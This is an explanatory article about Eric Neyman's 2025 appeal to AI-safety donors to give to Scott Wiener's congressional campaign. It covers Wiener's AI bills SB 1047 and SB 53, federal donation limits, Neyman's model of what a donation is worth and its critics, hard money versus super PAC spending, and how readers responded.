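# Eric Neyman's 2025 appeal to AI-safety donors to fund Scott Wiener's run for Congress

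## The October 2025 post, Wiener's AI bills and the rules on campaign donations

On 22 October 2025 Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco in the California State Senate, announced that he was running for the US House of Representatives. The same day Eric Neyman published *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025), asking people worried about AI to give Wiener's campaign up to $7,000 each, the legal limit on one person's donations to a candidate across a primary and a general election. Wiener had written two California bills on the most powerful AI systems, SB 1047 and SB 53. Neyman, who gave the full $7,000 himself, argued that helping to elect Wiener was a good way to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

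Neyman is a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, where he works on an algorithm for explaining surprising behavior in neural networks. He has a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Columbia University, with a thesis on reasoning under uncertainty. He wrote the post in under 24 hours and published it on his own blog. He also linked to it from a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He said on the forum that he was speaking for himself, not for the movement.

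Two days earlier, Neyman had made the same request for Alex Bores, a New York state legislator. *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) came out on 20 October, the day Bores launched his campaign for Congress. The RAISE Act, which had passed the New York legislature and was waiting for the governor's signature, applied to developers whose training runs cost more than $100 million. It would require them to follow a safety plan, report safety incidents and hold back any model that created an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Neyman also wrote that Wiener would probably run, but he considered donating to Wiener a slightly less good option, mostly because he was more confident that Bores would keep AI safety at the top of his agenda.

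Neyman's Wiener post was for readers whom the Bores post had persuaded. He advised them to give Bores the maximum first, and those who already had to give to Wiener that same day, since he estimated that a launch-day dollar to Wiener was worth about 75% as much as one to Bores. He added that people in federal policy jobs might prefer to wait until Nancy Pelosi retired, because Wiener was running for her seat and she was a powerful incumbent. Neyman also asked donors to use his link instead of Wiener's website, because a tag in the link showed the campaign that the money came from someone who cared about AI safety.

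### SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in 2024. "Frontier" models are the largest and most capable ones. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

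Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down the model and any copies and derivatives still under its control. Releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have been illegal. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. Employers could not have punished staff, or contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks, for taking their concerns to the authorities.

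Neyman's summary of the bill is broadly right but contains some errors. He wrote that it would have applied only to companies with training runs above $100 million, but it also covered companies that spent more than $10 million on large-scale fine-tuning (further training) of a covered model. He also wrote that developers would have had to publish safety test results. The bill instead required them to record and keep those results, and to publish redacted copies of the protocol and the audit report. His most important error concerns liability. He wrote that a company would have been liable if it broke the rules and caused critical harm, but the Attorney General could have sued over a violation before any harm occurred. Fines of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation, were available once a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent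 threat to public safety, which is a much lower threshold than mass casualties.

Neyman thought SB 1047 was "as light-touch as possible" for its purpose. Dean W. Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, argued that it would hold developers liable for crimes other people committed with their models, and that this would gradually end open-source frontier AI, which anyone can download and modify. Neyman attributed the opposition to big tech, but Ball described a broader group that included venture capitalists, startup founders, hundreds of academic researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, and several Democrats in Congress, among them Pelosi.

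The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Neyman wrote that Pelosi had urged the veto and may have caused it. He cited a market on the forecasting site Manifold, where the estimated chance that Newsom would sign fell from 50% to 35% on the news. The drop shows that forecasters thought her intervention mattered, but it is weak evidence about Newsom's reasons.

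### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier AI, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the group's recommendations, and California Assembly committee staff called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, as his office announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

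The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law drops SB 1047's outside audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Its new whistleblower rules are narrower than SB 1047's and protect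 only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, though Neyman described them as covering AI company employees.

SB 53 penalizes more than lying, although Neyman summed it up as a transparency bill under which "companies won't face consequences unless they lie". A large developer risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for making false statements, failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or breaking its own published framework, even if it does so openly.

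Still, the remark is partly right. Each company writes its own framework, and the law sets no minimum for how strict the safeguards in it must be. Senator Scott Wiener's own office stressed in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. A developer that honestly publishes a weak framework and follows it therefore has little to fear from the law.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The state's annual summaries of reported incidents and whistleblower complaints don't begin until 2027, so there are no official figures yet on how the law is working. An anonymous author, in a post that Neyman later published for them, described SB 53 and the RAISE Act as the only US laws designed to protect against catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

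### The case for Wiener

Neyman most admired Wiener for trying again after the veto. He argued that legislators usually drop a bill once a powerful industry opposes it, because few of them care enough to spend political capital and make enemies. Wiener repeatedly revised SB 1047 to widen its support, put up with a stream of personal attacks on Twitter, and, after the bill failed, introduced SB 53 the following year.

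Advocates who had worked with Wiener also told Neyman that he understood the technical details and had helped to craft the legislation, whereas many politicians would have just carried a text they were handed. Ball, by contrast, wrote that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that co-sponsored SB 1047, drafted it "in all but name", and that effective altruists had built up influence with Wiener over years of shared work on housing. The two accounts could both be true, since a legislator can master a text that others drafted. But Neyman was relying on Wiener's allies, and Ball was campaigning against the bill.

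Neyman also called Wiener the most effective of America's roughly 8,000 state legislators at passing important bills that would otherwise have failed. His evidence was his own reading of politics, the agreement of a couple of policy people, and an answer from ChatGPT, which declined to pick a legislator for the whole country but named Wiener the most effective in California. This evidence doesn't support a national ranking. It is easier to show that Wiener gets a lot done. Axios' *Scott Wiener launches bid for Pelosi's seat* (2025) credited him with a landmark reform of California's environmental review law, a law allowing denser housing near public transit, and bills on net neutrality and solar energy. Neyman valued the housing work for its own sake, as he supports "abundance", the pro-growth wing of the Democratic Party, which wants to build more homes and more clean energy.

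Members of Congress get less done than state legislators and have to choose their causes, and Neyman guessed that Wiener would put housing and growth before AI. Wiener's answers to Axios that day fit this guess. Asked for the first three things he would do in office, he named public housing, clean energy and health care, with AI regulation further down among his other priorities. His launch video was mostly about resisting President Trump, according to Piedmont Exedra's *It's official*. Campaign messages only loosely predict what a politician does once elected, though, and Neyman thought AI could well become Wiener's first priority if the public came to care about it more. He also hoped that donations would show Wiener and other politicians that people concerned about AI safety support those who take on hard fights for them.

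Neyman also reported that supporters of AI regulation disagreed about whether SB 1047 had helped their cause. Some thought the bill had done net harm by provoking big tech into organized opposition. Others thought its ideas had outlived the veto and shaped later bills. Neyman leaned towards the second view but was not sure. Both views have some support. The path from the veto to the expert group to SB 53 is well documented, and in his earlier post, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman wrote that Bores made AI safety his first priority after seeing SB 1047 fail. He also mentioned a new $100 million political fund created by OpenAI's president and a prominent venture capitalist to fight AI regulation. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without SB 1047.

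### The race in October 2025

Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, was 85 and had not said whether she would run again. Matthew S. Bajko reported in *Political Notebook*, a column in the Bay Area Reporter, that she had promised only not to announce a decision before a special election on 4 November. Wiener had long said that he would wait for her to step aside. He now told Bajko that the race had already started and he was "not temporarily in this race". Pelosi announced her retirement about two weeks after Wiener's launch.

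Saikat Chakrabarti, a 39-year-old former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and an early engineer at the payments company Stripe, had entered the race first. He had put $720,000 of his own money into his campaign, and Neyman expected him to keep paying for most of it. On 1 July the campaign had $95,384 left, compared with more than $867,000 for Wiener and more than $1.5 million for Pelosi. Neyman suspected that Wiener had entered early to stop support from gathering around Chakrabarti while others waited for Pelosi to decide whether to run. Connie Chan, a progressive member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, was rumored to be considering a bid if the seat came open. Neyman later edited the post to add that Pelosi would probably back her.

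California uses a top-two primary. All candidates appear on one ballot, on 2 June 2026 for this race, and the top two advance to the 3 November general election regardless of party. In a city as Democratic as San Francisco, both can easily be Democrats, leaving Republicans and independents to choose between them. Neyman thought those voters would probably prefer Wiener to Chakrabarti.

### Donation limits, refunds and super PACs

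Money given directly to a candidate's campaign is called hard money, and the campaign decides how to spend it. The law requires public disclosure of these donations, which is why Neyman warned readers that giving could affect some careers. The law also caps them at $3,500 per person for each election, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance. The primary and the general count as separate elections, so one person can give up to $7,000 across the two. US citizens and permanent residents ("green card holders") may give, but other foreign nationals may not, as the FEC's *Foreign nationals* (2017) explains.

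A donor can give the whole $7,000 at the start, but the second half is for the general election, and a candidate who loses the primary cannot keep it as general-election money. Neyman told readers that they would get it back, but the FEC's *General contributions after a primary loss* gives campaigns 60 days to refund the money, redesignate it for another election or reattribute it to another donor.

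The top-two system made a refund less likely for Wiener's donors than for Bores's. Bores's main contest was the Democratic primary in New York, and if he lost it, donors who had given the maximum would get half back. Wiener could finish second in June, advance to the general election and lose in November, with all the money spent. Neyman still recommended giving the full $7,000, because Wiener would also have more use for the second half in a competitive general election.

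Super PACs work under different rules. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums, including from corporations and labor unions, and spend them for or against candidates. The FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures* defines this kind of spending as paying any amount for a message that "expressly advocates" a candidate's election or defeat, without coordinating with a candidate, campaign or party. A super PAC could therefore spend millions telling San Franciscans to vote for or against Wiener, as long as it did not plan the advertisements with any of the campaigns.

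## How the post estimated what a donation to Wiener was worth

Neyman estimated the value of a donation to Wiener by starting with his estimate for Bores and asking how far the same money would go in San Francisco. His unit was the Bores launch-day dollar (B$), the good done by one dollar given to Bores on the day he launched his campaign. The 75% figure for Wiener is therefore 0.75 B$.

### The estimate for Bores

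Bores was running in New York's 12th congressional district, where the Democratic primary winner is almost certain to win the seat. Extra votes would change the result only if Bores would otherwise lose the primary narrowly, so Neyman needed to estimate the probability of that. He expected Micah Lasher, a state legislator and the favorite, to get about 35% of the vote, Bores 25%, city council member Erik Bottcher 15%, and other candidates the rest.

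He began with a very simple model. Suppose the gap between first and second place is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points. It then has a 1 in 30 chance of being less than one point. Neyman gave Bores a two-thirds chance of being in the top two of such a close race, and a one-half chance of being the loser if he was:

1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/90, or about 1.1%

Neyman then simulated the election, drawing random vote shares that averaged to his guesses. Bores lost by less than one point in about 1.45% of the simulations, and Neyman preferred this figure. He expected 90,000 voters, so 1,000 votes would be slightly more than one point. That gave Bores a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.

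Neyman next estimated the price of a vote. He usually assumes that a campaign in a low-profile primary gains one vote for every extra $100 it spends on advertisements and flyers. He tripled this for Bores because the district's wealthy residents would fund the campaigns well and because advertising in New York is expensive. At $300 each, 1,000 votes cost $300,000 and have a 1.6% chance of deciding the race, so raising the probability of winning by one percentage point costs about $190,000.

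Neyman then adjusted for timing. Politicians and unions prefer to endorse candidates who look likely to win, and a large early total can discourage rivals from entering. Political operatives told him that early money was worth two to four times as much as late money. He stayed near the low end because operatives have an incentive to make giving seem urgent. He used a multiplier of 2 for donations made later in 2025 and 2.5 for launch day, when campaigns often announce how much they raised. In a follow-up that December, Neyman wrote that donations to Bores would lose almost half their value after the 31st, partly because January donations would not become public until April.

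Neyman's last adjustment was for the technology industry's new super PAC, which might spend more against Bores if he raised more. Neyman thought it was 80% likely that the super PAC would already be involved, in which case he guessed that an extra $1 million for Bores would lead it to spend about $300,000 more. He also gave the extra million a 5% chance of drawing the super PAC into a race it would otherwise have ignored, where it would spend about $2 million. He counted a super PAC dollar as a quarter as effective as an early donation, so this spending would cancel 8.5% of the benefit, which he rounded up to 10%.

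The post's final estimate was a cost of about $105,000 per percentage point for donations later in 2025 and $85,000 on launch day. Neyman's 50% interval for the launch-day figure was $40,000 to $170,000, meaning he thought there was an even chance that the true value fell in that range.

### From Bores to Wiener

Wiener's chances depended heavily on whether Pelosi retired, which Neyman thought was 60% likely. He gave Wiener a 45% chance of winning if she did and 10% if she didn't, or roughly 30% overall.

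Money helps a candidate most when their chances are near even. On the S-shaped curve that Neyman had in mind, the effect of a little extra support is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. That is about 0.25 for a candidate at 45%, 0.16 for one at 20%, where Neyman placed Bores, and 0.09 for one at 10%. If Pelosi retired, a little extra support would therefore help Wiener more than Bores. But Wiener had already raised $1 million, so each further dollar would add less, and he was so well known locally that early money would do less to win him endorsements. Neyman judged that a dollar to Wiener would be 90% as effective as one to Bores if Pelosi retired, and 30% as effective if she stayed.

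He also had to compare the value of the two men winning. For AI safety, he thought Wiener would be about 70% as valuable in Congress as Bores, mainly because Wiener might put other causes first. About half of Bores's expected impact came from the chance that he would later hold higher office, such as a cabinet post, and Neyman thought Wiener was 1.5 times as likely to get that far:

(0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 1.5 × 0.7) = 0.875

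Wiener's election was therefore worth 87.5% as much as Bores's. The value of a donation in helping Wiener win was:

(0.6 × 0.9 × 0.875) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.875) = 0.58 B$

Neyman added two smaller effects. One was that strong fundraising might persuade Pelosi to avoid a hard primary. He guessed that another $1 million for Wiener would make her 2 percentage points more likely to retire. Her retirement would raise Wiener's chances by 35 points, so the million would add 0.7 points, compared with about 11 points if it went to Bores. Adjusted for the value of Wiener's election, the effect was worth 0.7 × 0.875 / 11, or about 0.06 B$. The people Neyman consulted disagreed widely about this effect. Strong fundraising might even have made Pelosi less likely to retire, if she was holding the seat until her daughter Christine had a good chance of winning it.

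The other addition was 0.11 B$ for strengthening ties between Wiener and AI safety advocates after the difficult fight over SB 1047. Neyman published no calculation for this number, which is about 15% of the 0.75 B$ total. The total excludes any encouragement the donations might give other politicians.

### Giving at once or waiting for Pelosi

Donors could also wait, give to Wiener only if Pelosi retired, and spend the money on something else if she stayed. Neyman used c for the value of a donor's next-best use of a dollar, relative to a dollar given to Bores on the day his campaign launched. If the next-best use did half as much good, c would be 0.5.

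| Effect, in B$ per dollar | Give on launch day | Wait for Pelosi to retire |
|---|---|---|
| Helping Wiener win | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Making Pelosi likelier to retire | 0.06 | 0 |
| Ties with Wiener | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Other use of the money if she stays | 0 | 0.4c |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.46 + 0.4c |

The 0.38 is the product of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.875, where 0.6 is the chance that Pelosi would retire and 0.8 reflects a 20% penalty for giving later. Neyman thought the penalty could be as low as 10% if she retired soon or as high as 40% if she waited until 2026.

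Waiting beats giving at once when 0.46 + 0.4c is more than 0.75, which happens when c is above about 0.72. But when c is above about 0.77, it is larger than 0.46 + 0.4c, so the donor does better still by spending the money elsewhere straight away. Waiting is therefore the best choice only when c is between about 0.72 and 0.77, and even then it gains the donor less than 0.02 B$ per dollar.

Few readers who shared Neyman's views would have been in that band. Neyman set c at about 0.5 for building relationships between AI safety advocates and members of Congress, and below 0.2 for almost every other kind of donation. By December he was more emphatic, and estimated that donating to Bores that month did about 25 times as much good as donating to a standard AI safety charity such as the Long-Term Future Fund. He lowered this to about 10 times for donors who cared only about preventing an AI takeover.

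The advice to give at once depended on the 60% estimate for Pelosi's retirement, and Neyman admitted he was "kind of flying blind" on it. Betting markets were little help. A betting market on Kalshi put her chance of retiring at 22%, but experienced traders thought its rules covered only leaving office early. Another market implied at least 85%, but hardly anyone traded in it. The value of c at which waiting became better fell to 0.53 if the chance of retirement was 40%, and to 0.42 if it was 20%. At those odds, a donor who could fund relationship-building in Congress would have done better to wait.

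When Pelosi announced her retirement on 6 November, Neyman renewed his appeal to people who had held back. They had lost little by waiting, because the announcement came two weeks after the launch, close to the quickest case he had considered. If he had known on launch day that she would retire, he would have valued a donation to Wiener at 0.97 B$, almost the same as one to Bores.

### What $7,000 would achieve

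The post did not state how much a single donation would raise Wiener's chances, but its figures imply an estimate. Averaged over Pelosi's two possible decisions, a donation was 66% as effective for Wiener as for Bores (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3). Dividing the $85,000 per percentage point for Bores by 0.66 gives roughly $129,000 per percentage point for Wiener. A $7,000 donation would raise Wiener's chance of winning by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 1,800, leaving aside its effect on Pelosi's decision.

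Getting from there to existential risk takes another estimate from the Bores post. Neyman thought that wise rather than unwise decisions on AI by the US government would change the probability of an existential catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. He gave Congress 10% of the government's influence, guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, and doubled the result to allow for higher office:

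5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

With Wiener's election worth 87.5% as much, a $7,000 donation would reduce existential risk by about 1 in 10 million. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive today, the donation would save more than 700 lives on average. This is why Neyman could argue that supporting Bores compared well with causes outside AI even without counting future generations. For the same reason, the donation could look worthwhile even if the estimate were far too high.

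However, this last step is much more speculative than the election model. Researchers can study how campaign spending affects votes, but there is no comparable evidence on how much one representative changes the risk from AI. Congress has 535 voting members, so a 2% improvement from one of them is more than ten times an equal share of influence. Neyman reasoned that Bores might be the only member to make AI safety a priority. That is plausible, but no one can confidently convert it into a percentage. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because a prominent champion could provoke stronger opposition. For someone whose goal is to reduce existential risk, the 1 in 10 million figure is best read as an illustration of Neyman's beliefs.

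### Checking the cost per vote

In November 2025 Michael Dickens rebuilt the Bores model in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) called the model's structure "very reasonable" and kept most of Neyman's central guesses, but was less certain about them. Dickens's 50% interval for the cost of one percentage point was $36,000 to $380,000, compared with Neyman's $40,000 to $170,000 for launch day. Dickens used the lower multiplier for early money, so the fairer comparison is with donations made later in 2025, for which Dickens inferred a range of $49,000 to $210,000 from Neyman's figures. The top of Dickens's range is about twice the top of either of the other two.

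Because the two models share a structure and most of their inputs, their agreement is not independent evidence that the central estimate is right. The cost of a vote was by far the largest source of uncertainty, with the upper end of Dickens's 50% range ten times the lower end. Applying the same 66% conversion to this wider range gives roughly $55,000 to $575,000 per point for Wiener, so $7,000 would add between 0.01 and 0.13 percentage points. Dickens also thought that 10% was too small an allowance for the opposition's response, but had no evidence for a better number.

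Neyman said he had no good source for his starting figure of $100 per vote, which he based on intuition and numbers that experts had mentioned casually. Published estimates are of a similar size. In *Votes or Money?* (2007), Bombardini and Trebbi calculated that an extra vote costs a politician between $100 and $400, depending on the district. The 2011 journal version gave an average of $145. These figures come from elections between 1990 and 2000, so they would be higher in today's money. According to Slate, the economist Steven Levitt's work on rematches between candidates implied about $175 per vote, while Thomas Stratmann estimated that $100,000 would buy 1,686 votes, or about $59 each. Neyman's $300 for New York is higher than most of these estimates, which makes it more cautious.

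Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of how much campaign contact and advertising change people's choice of candidate in general elections is zero. Most voters follow their party. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party and voters can't use party labels to choose between them. This supports Neyman's assumption that money matters in a primary. The same reasoning should apply to a November contest between two Democrats, which California's top-two system made likely in San Francisco. Against a Republican, party labels would have made advertising much less useful.

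The multiplier for early money has less support. Kalla and Broockman found that persuasion long before an election usually fades by election day, so the case for giving early has to rest on endorsements and on discouraging rivals, as Neyman's did. Some evidence suggests that donors help candidates in ways other than giving money. In *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence*, Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2024) found that when a major donor to a House candidate died, the candidate's probability of election fell by about 2.8 percentage points. The size of the donor's contributions did not explain the drop, which seemed to come from the loss of the donor's network and influence on other givers. But the study covered the 1,000 largest political donors in each election cycle. A software engineer giving $7,000 has no comparable network, and the result does not show that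 early donations are worth twice as much as late ones.

A forum post a month after Bores's launch offered a different check based on betting odds. Bores had raised $1.2 million almost immediately, and Kalshi gave him a 10.5% chance of winning the nomination. If the money accounted for all of that chance, each percentage point cost about $120,000. The post's author called this estimate "very, very, rough and optimistic", since Bores would presumably have had some chance with less money. At Neyman's launch-day estimate of $85,000 per point, $1.2 million should have added 14 points, more than his entire chance of winning according to the market, which suggests that $85,000 was too low. But the odds are also weak evidence, because only about $48,000 had been traded and the price had jumped from 8% to 44% and fallen back to 6% within two days of the launch.

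Wiener's 0.75 is the value of a donation to him relative to one to Bores, so these doubts affect it less than they affect the comparison with other uses of the money. If votes cost twice as much as Neyman thought in both cities, the 0.75 would barely change, but both campaigns would look worse next to research or charity.

### Losing Wiener from the State Senate

Neyman later added a note admitting that he had left out a downside. If Wiener lost the race for Congress, he could stay in the State Senate through 2027 and 2028, until term limits forced him out. A donation that helped him win would therefore help remove him from a job in which Neyman thought he was exceptionally effective.

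Neyman thought another omission almost cancelled this out. If Wiener lost and went back to Sacramento, donors would still have strengthened his ties with AI safety advocates, and he would have two more years to act on them. This benefit applies whenever Wiener loses, which Neyman thought about 70% likely, whereas the downside arises only in the rare case where the money tips the election. Even a small increase in goodwill could therefore make up for a sizable downside.

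The answer depends on how much those two years were worth. Helping Wiener win, directly or through Pelosi's retirement, accounts for 0.64 of the 0.75 B$. If two more years in the State Senate were worth a quarter as much as his election to Congress, the omitted loss would be 0.16 B$. Goodwill after a defeat would then have to be worth more than the 0.11 B$ Neyman allowed for ties in the original estimate. If the two years were worth a tenth as much, the loss would be 0.06 B$ and his claim would be easier to accept. Neyman offered to share a quantitative model of the question but did not include its numbers in the post, and he said his conclusion might change.

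## Direct donations, super PAC spending and how readers responded

Neyman's estimate assumed that donors would give directly to the campaign rather than to a super PAC. He compared the two only briefly, in an appendix to *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*. He counted a super PAC dollar as worth a quarter as much as a dollar given early to the campaign, because outside spending does little to attract endorsements and a super PAC cannot coordinate with the campaign. His case for donating rested on the value of early money, ties with the candidate and the example it would set for other politicians. Other writers used the comparison to argue for giving directly.

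### Why a dollar may go further inside a campaign

Scott Alexander made this argument on the day Bores launched his campaign, in an Astral Codex Ten blog post that drew on conversations with political consultants. Candidates prefer hard money, he wrote, but it is harder to get because one billionaire can fund a super PAC, whereas a campaign needs many donors who can each afford thousands of dollars. Alexander thought the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC owed much of its power to such donors, and that effective altruists could match them. If a thousand people gave $7,000 each, candidates would receive $7 million. Even politicians in safe seats want hard money, because they can pass it on to colleagues or the party and earn goodwill that later helps them win leadership positions.

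Hard money also buys cheaper advertising. A federal rule makes broadcasters charge candidates their lowest rate in the weeks before an election, according to *Dollars in political giving are less fungible than you might think* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The rule does not cover super PACs, which usually pay two to three times as much for the same slot at peak times, so the post values a dollar of hard money at two to three times a dollar given to a super PAC. The discount applies only to broadcast advertising, not to spending on flyers or staff.

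Direct donations also give a campaign more control over how money is spent. In Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, published in May 2026, the political strategist Brendan Steinhauser pointed out that a campaign can pay its own staff and choose its own message. If an outside group makes a foolish ad, the candidate may suffer for it without being able to stop it. Steinhauser, who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, would fully fund the campaign first and then still welcome a few million dollars from outside.

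In June 2026, Tom Smith, who volunteered for Bores, gave some small examples to argue that an extra $3,500 could make a real difference to a campaign. He said Bores's best volunteer was losing an hour and a half a day because the campaign would not pay for a parking space near his home. It also declined to pay for a graphic designer. But the examples could equally show that the campaign was spending its money badly, which would make its control over the money less valuable.

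Estimates of direct donations' advantage over super PAC spending vary. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025), an anonymous post that Zach Stein-Perlman shared on a friend's behalf, estimates that giving through super PACs and similar routes is worth less than a fifth as much as donating directly, with rare exceptions. Neyman's factor of four compares super PAC spending with early donations, which he considered twice as valuable as late ones. Without the bonus for giving early, he values direct donations only about twice as much as super PAC spending. All these numbers come from conversations and judgment, and nobody has measured the difference directly.

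Smith's evidence suggests that the choice of race can matter more than whether the money is a direct donation or super PAC spending. In Iowa's 2026 Democratic Senate primary, a super PAC spent about $10 million supporting Josh Turek, who went from 15 points behind in the polls to winning by about 25. Smith estimated that this cost about $130 per net vote, which he raised to $200 in case other events had helped Turek. He thought a $3,500 donation to Bores in the last weeks of the campaign would gain about four votes, or one for every $875. A single before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the advertisements caused the swing in Iowa, but outside spending in a state where advertising is cheap may well gain more votes per dollar than a late direct donation in Manhattan, where advertising is expensive and voters had already seen a lot of it.

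### $880,000 against $25 million

Transformer also counted the direct donations that AI company employees had made by the end of March 2026. Federal filings listed 302 donations from Anthropic employees, totaling more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, totaling more than $300,000. The median Anthropic donation was $3,500, the cap for a single election. Anthropic's donors had given over $12,500 each on average, which is legal because the cap applies to each candidate separately. These totals may be slightly low, since the filings list only donors who have given at least $200. Meanwhile, AI-related super PACs had put about $25 million into races.

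A reader commenting on the Transformer article objected that hard money would have to be roughly 20 times as efficient to have the same influence, and asked whether that had ever happened. The gap is 28 to 1 for Anthropic's employees alone and 21 to 1 with OpenAI's included. No estimate of hard money's advantage is close to that large. If a direct dollar is worth between two and five super PAC dollars, the employees' $1.18 million was worth between $2.4 million and $5.9 million of outside spending. The reader was right that the donations could not match the super PACs overall, and "secret weapon" overstated their influence.

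But the objection does not weaken Neyman's advice to individuals. Someone with $7,000 to give does better donating to the campaign than to a super PAC, even if the advantage is only two to one. The cap limits how much each donor can give to the campaign, so someone with $1 million to spend on one race would have to put nearly all of it elsewhere. Some of the $25 million also supported the employees' preferred candidates rather than opposing them.

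Bores's race shows both the promise and the limits of direct donations. The Information reported that AI-affiliated groups spent nearly $30 million for and against him, and that he lost the June primary by about 5,000 votes. On Smith's figures, about 200 more donations of $3,500 on launch day would have closed that gap, while closing it in the final weeks would have taken 1,250. Even 200 is a lot, given Smith's finding that the median candidate with substantial funds in an open House primary has just 28 donors who give the full $7,000.

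### The example to other politicians

Super PAC spending can also send other politicians a message, possibly a stronger one than the encouragement Neyman hoped donations would give. Alexander described how Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, spent $10 million in 2024 attacking Katie Porter, a Senate candidate and critic of the industry. She came third, and though nobody can prove that the advertisements caused her defeat, politicians took the spending as a warning.

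Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president helped fund, copied this strategy against Bores. Neyman's April 2026 post *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* argued that the attacks had raised Bores's chances by bringing him favorable press coverage. But contacts in Washington told Neyman that members of Congress were being advised to avoid pro-safety positions for fear of the same treatment. He expected politicians to draw very different lessons from a narrow win and a narrow loss, even though the difference would be weak evidence of the super PAC's real strength.

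By that reasoning, Bores's defeat weakened the example his donors had hoped to set. Brad Carson, who set up the pro-safety super PAC network Public First, called the loss a "tactical defeat" in an interview with The Information. Leo Schwartz, who wrote the article, thought the win had done Leading the Future more harm than good, because its spending had turned AI into a national election issue.

### The response on the forums

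The Wiener post attracted little discussion. One commenter on the forum LessWrong had given the maximum to both Wiener and Bores. They accepted that the money might do more for Bores but were more excited about Wiener because he was closer to home, supported building more housing and had a better chance of winning. Another asked whether donors should email the campaign to explain why they had given. This commenter reasoned that about 143 maximum donations add up to $1 million, so people worried about AI could make up a large share of Wiener's major donors, and the campaign should know that. A third warned that donors would start getting a lot of political spam.

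The only exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum was about bank transfers. In December, a reader asked how to avoid the 4% fee that the payment service ActBlue keeps from each donation, which comes to $280 on a $7,000 donation. Neyman answered that he no longer recommended transfers, because too many people who planned to make one never did.

Readers had more to say about *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*. One calculated from Neyman's figures that reducing existential risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would cost $4 million to $5 million, and had seen others call $100 million a good bet for the same reduction. Another was troubled that Bores had talked about winning "the AI race", and doubted that he would support strong regulation. A reader also asked about refunds if Bores lost the primary. Neyman said that one losing campaign had taken about nine months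 to return his money, and suggested setting a reminder.

Few comments opposed the appeal outright, but that does not mean most readers acted on it. Smith recalled that the AI safety community was at first "shockingly skeptical" about donating to Bores. Many who refused on launch day gave after others had, when the same money did less good.

### Career and privacy costs

Readers disagreed most sharply about how a public donation could affect a donor's career. Under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Marcus Abramovitch argued that "nobody cares" and that employers do not look up donations. He added that a gift to one of the few politicians taking AI risk seriously is easy to defend, and that people in politics forgive worse, as when JD Vance became Donald Trump's vice president after once calling him an idiot.

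A commenter called Dicentra replied that this was irresponsible advice for anyone considering government work. Current government employees had told Dicentra that the Trump administration was illegally checking whether people had supported Democrats. Abramovitch then softened his claim by "maybe 20% or so", but still said that people overestimate their chances of going into government.

The two were partly talking about different people. Abramovitch was thinking of the typical donor, while Dicentra was thinking of someone who might apply for a federal job. Neyman also believed the administration was probably discriminating based on donations for some roles. He concluded that, judged by the good it would do, giving $7,000 was right for most technical AI safety researchers but a close call for people working on AI governance. All of this evidence is second-hand, so the size of the risk is hard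 to judge.

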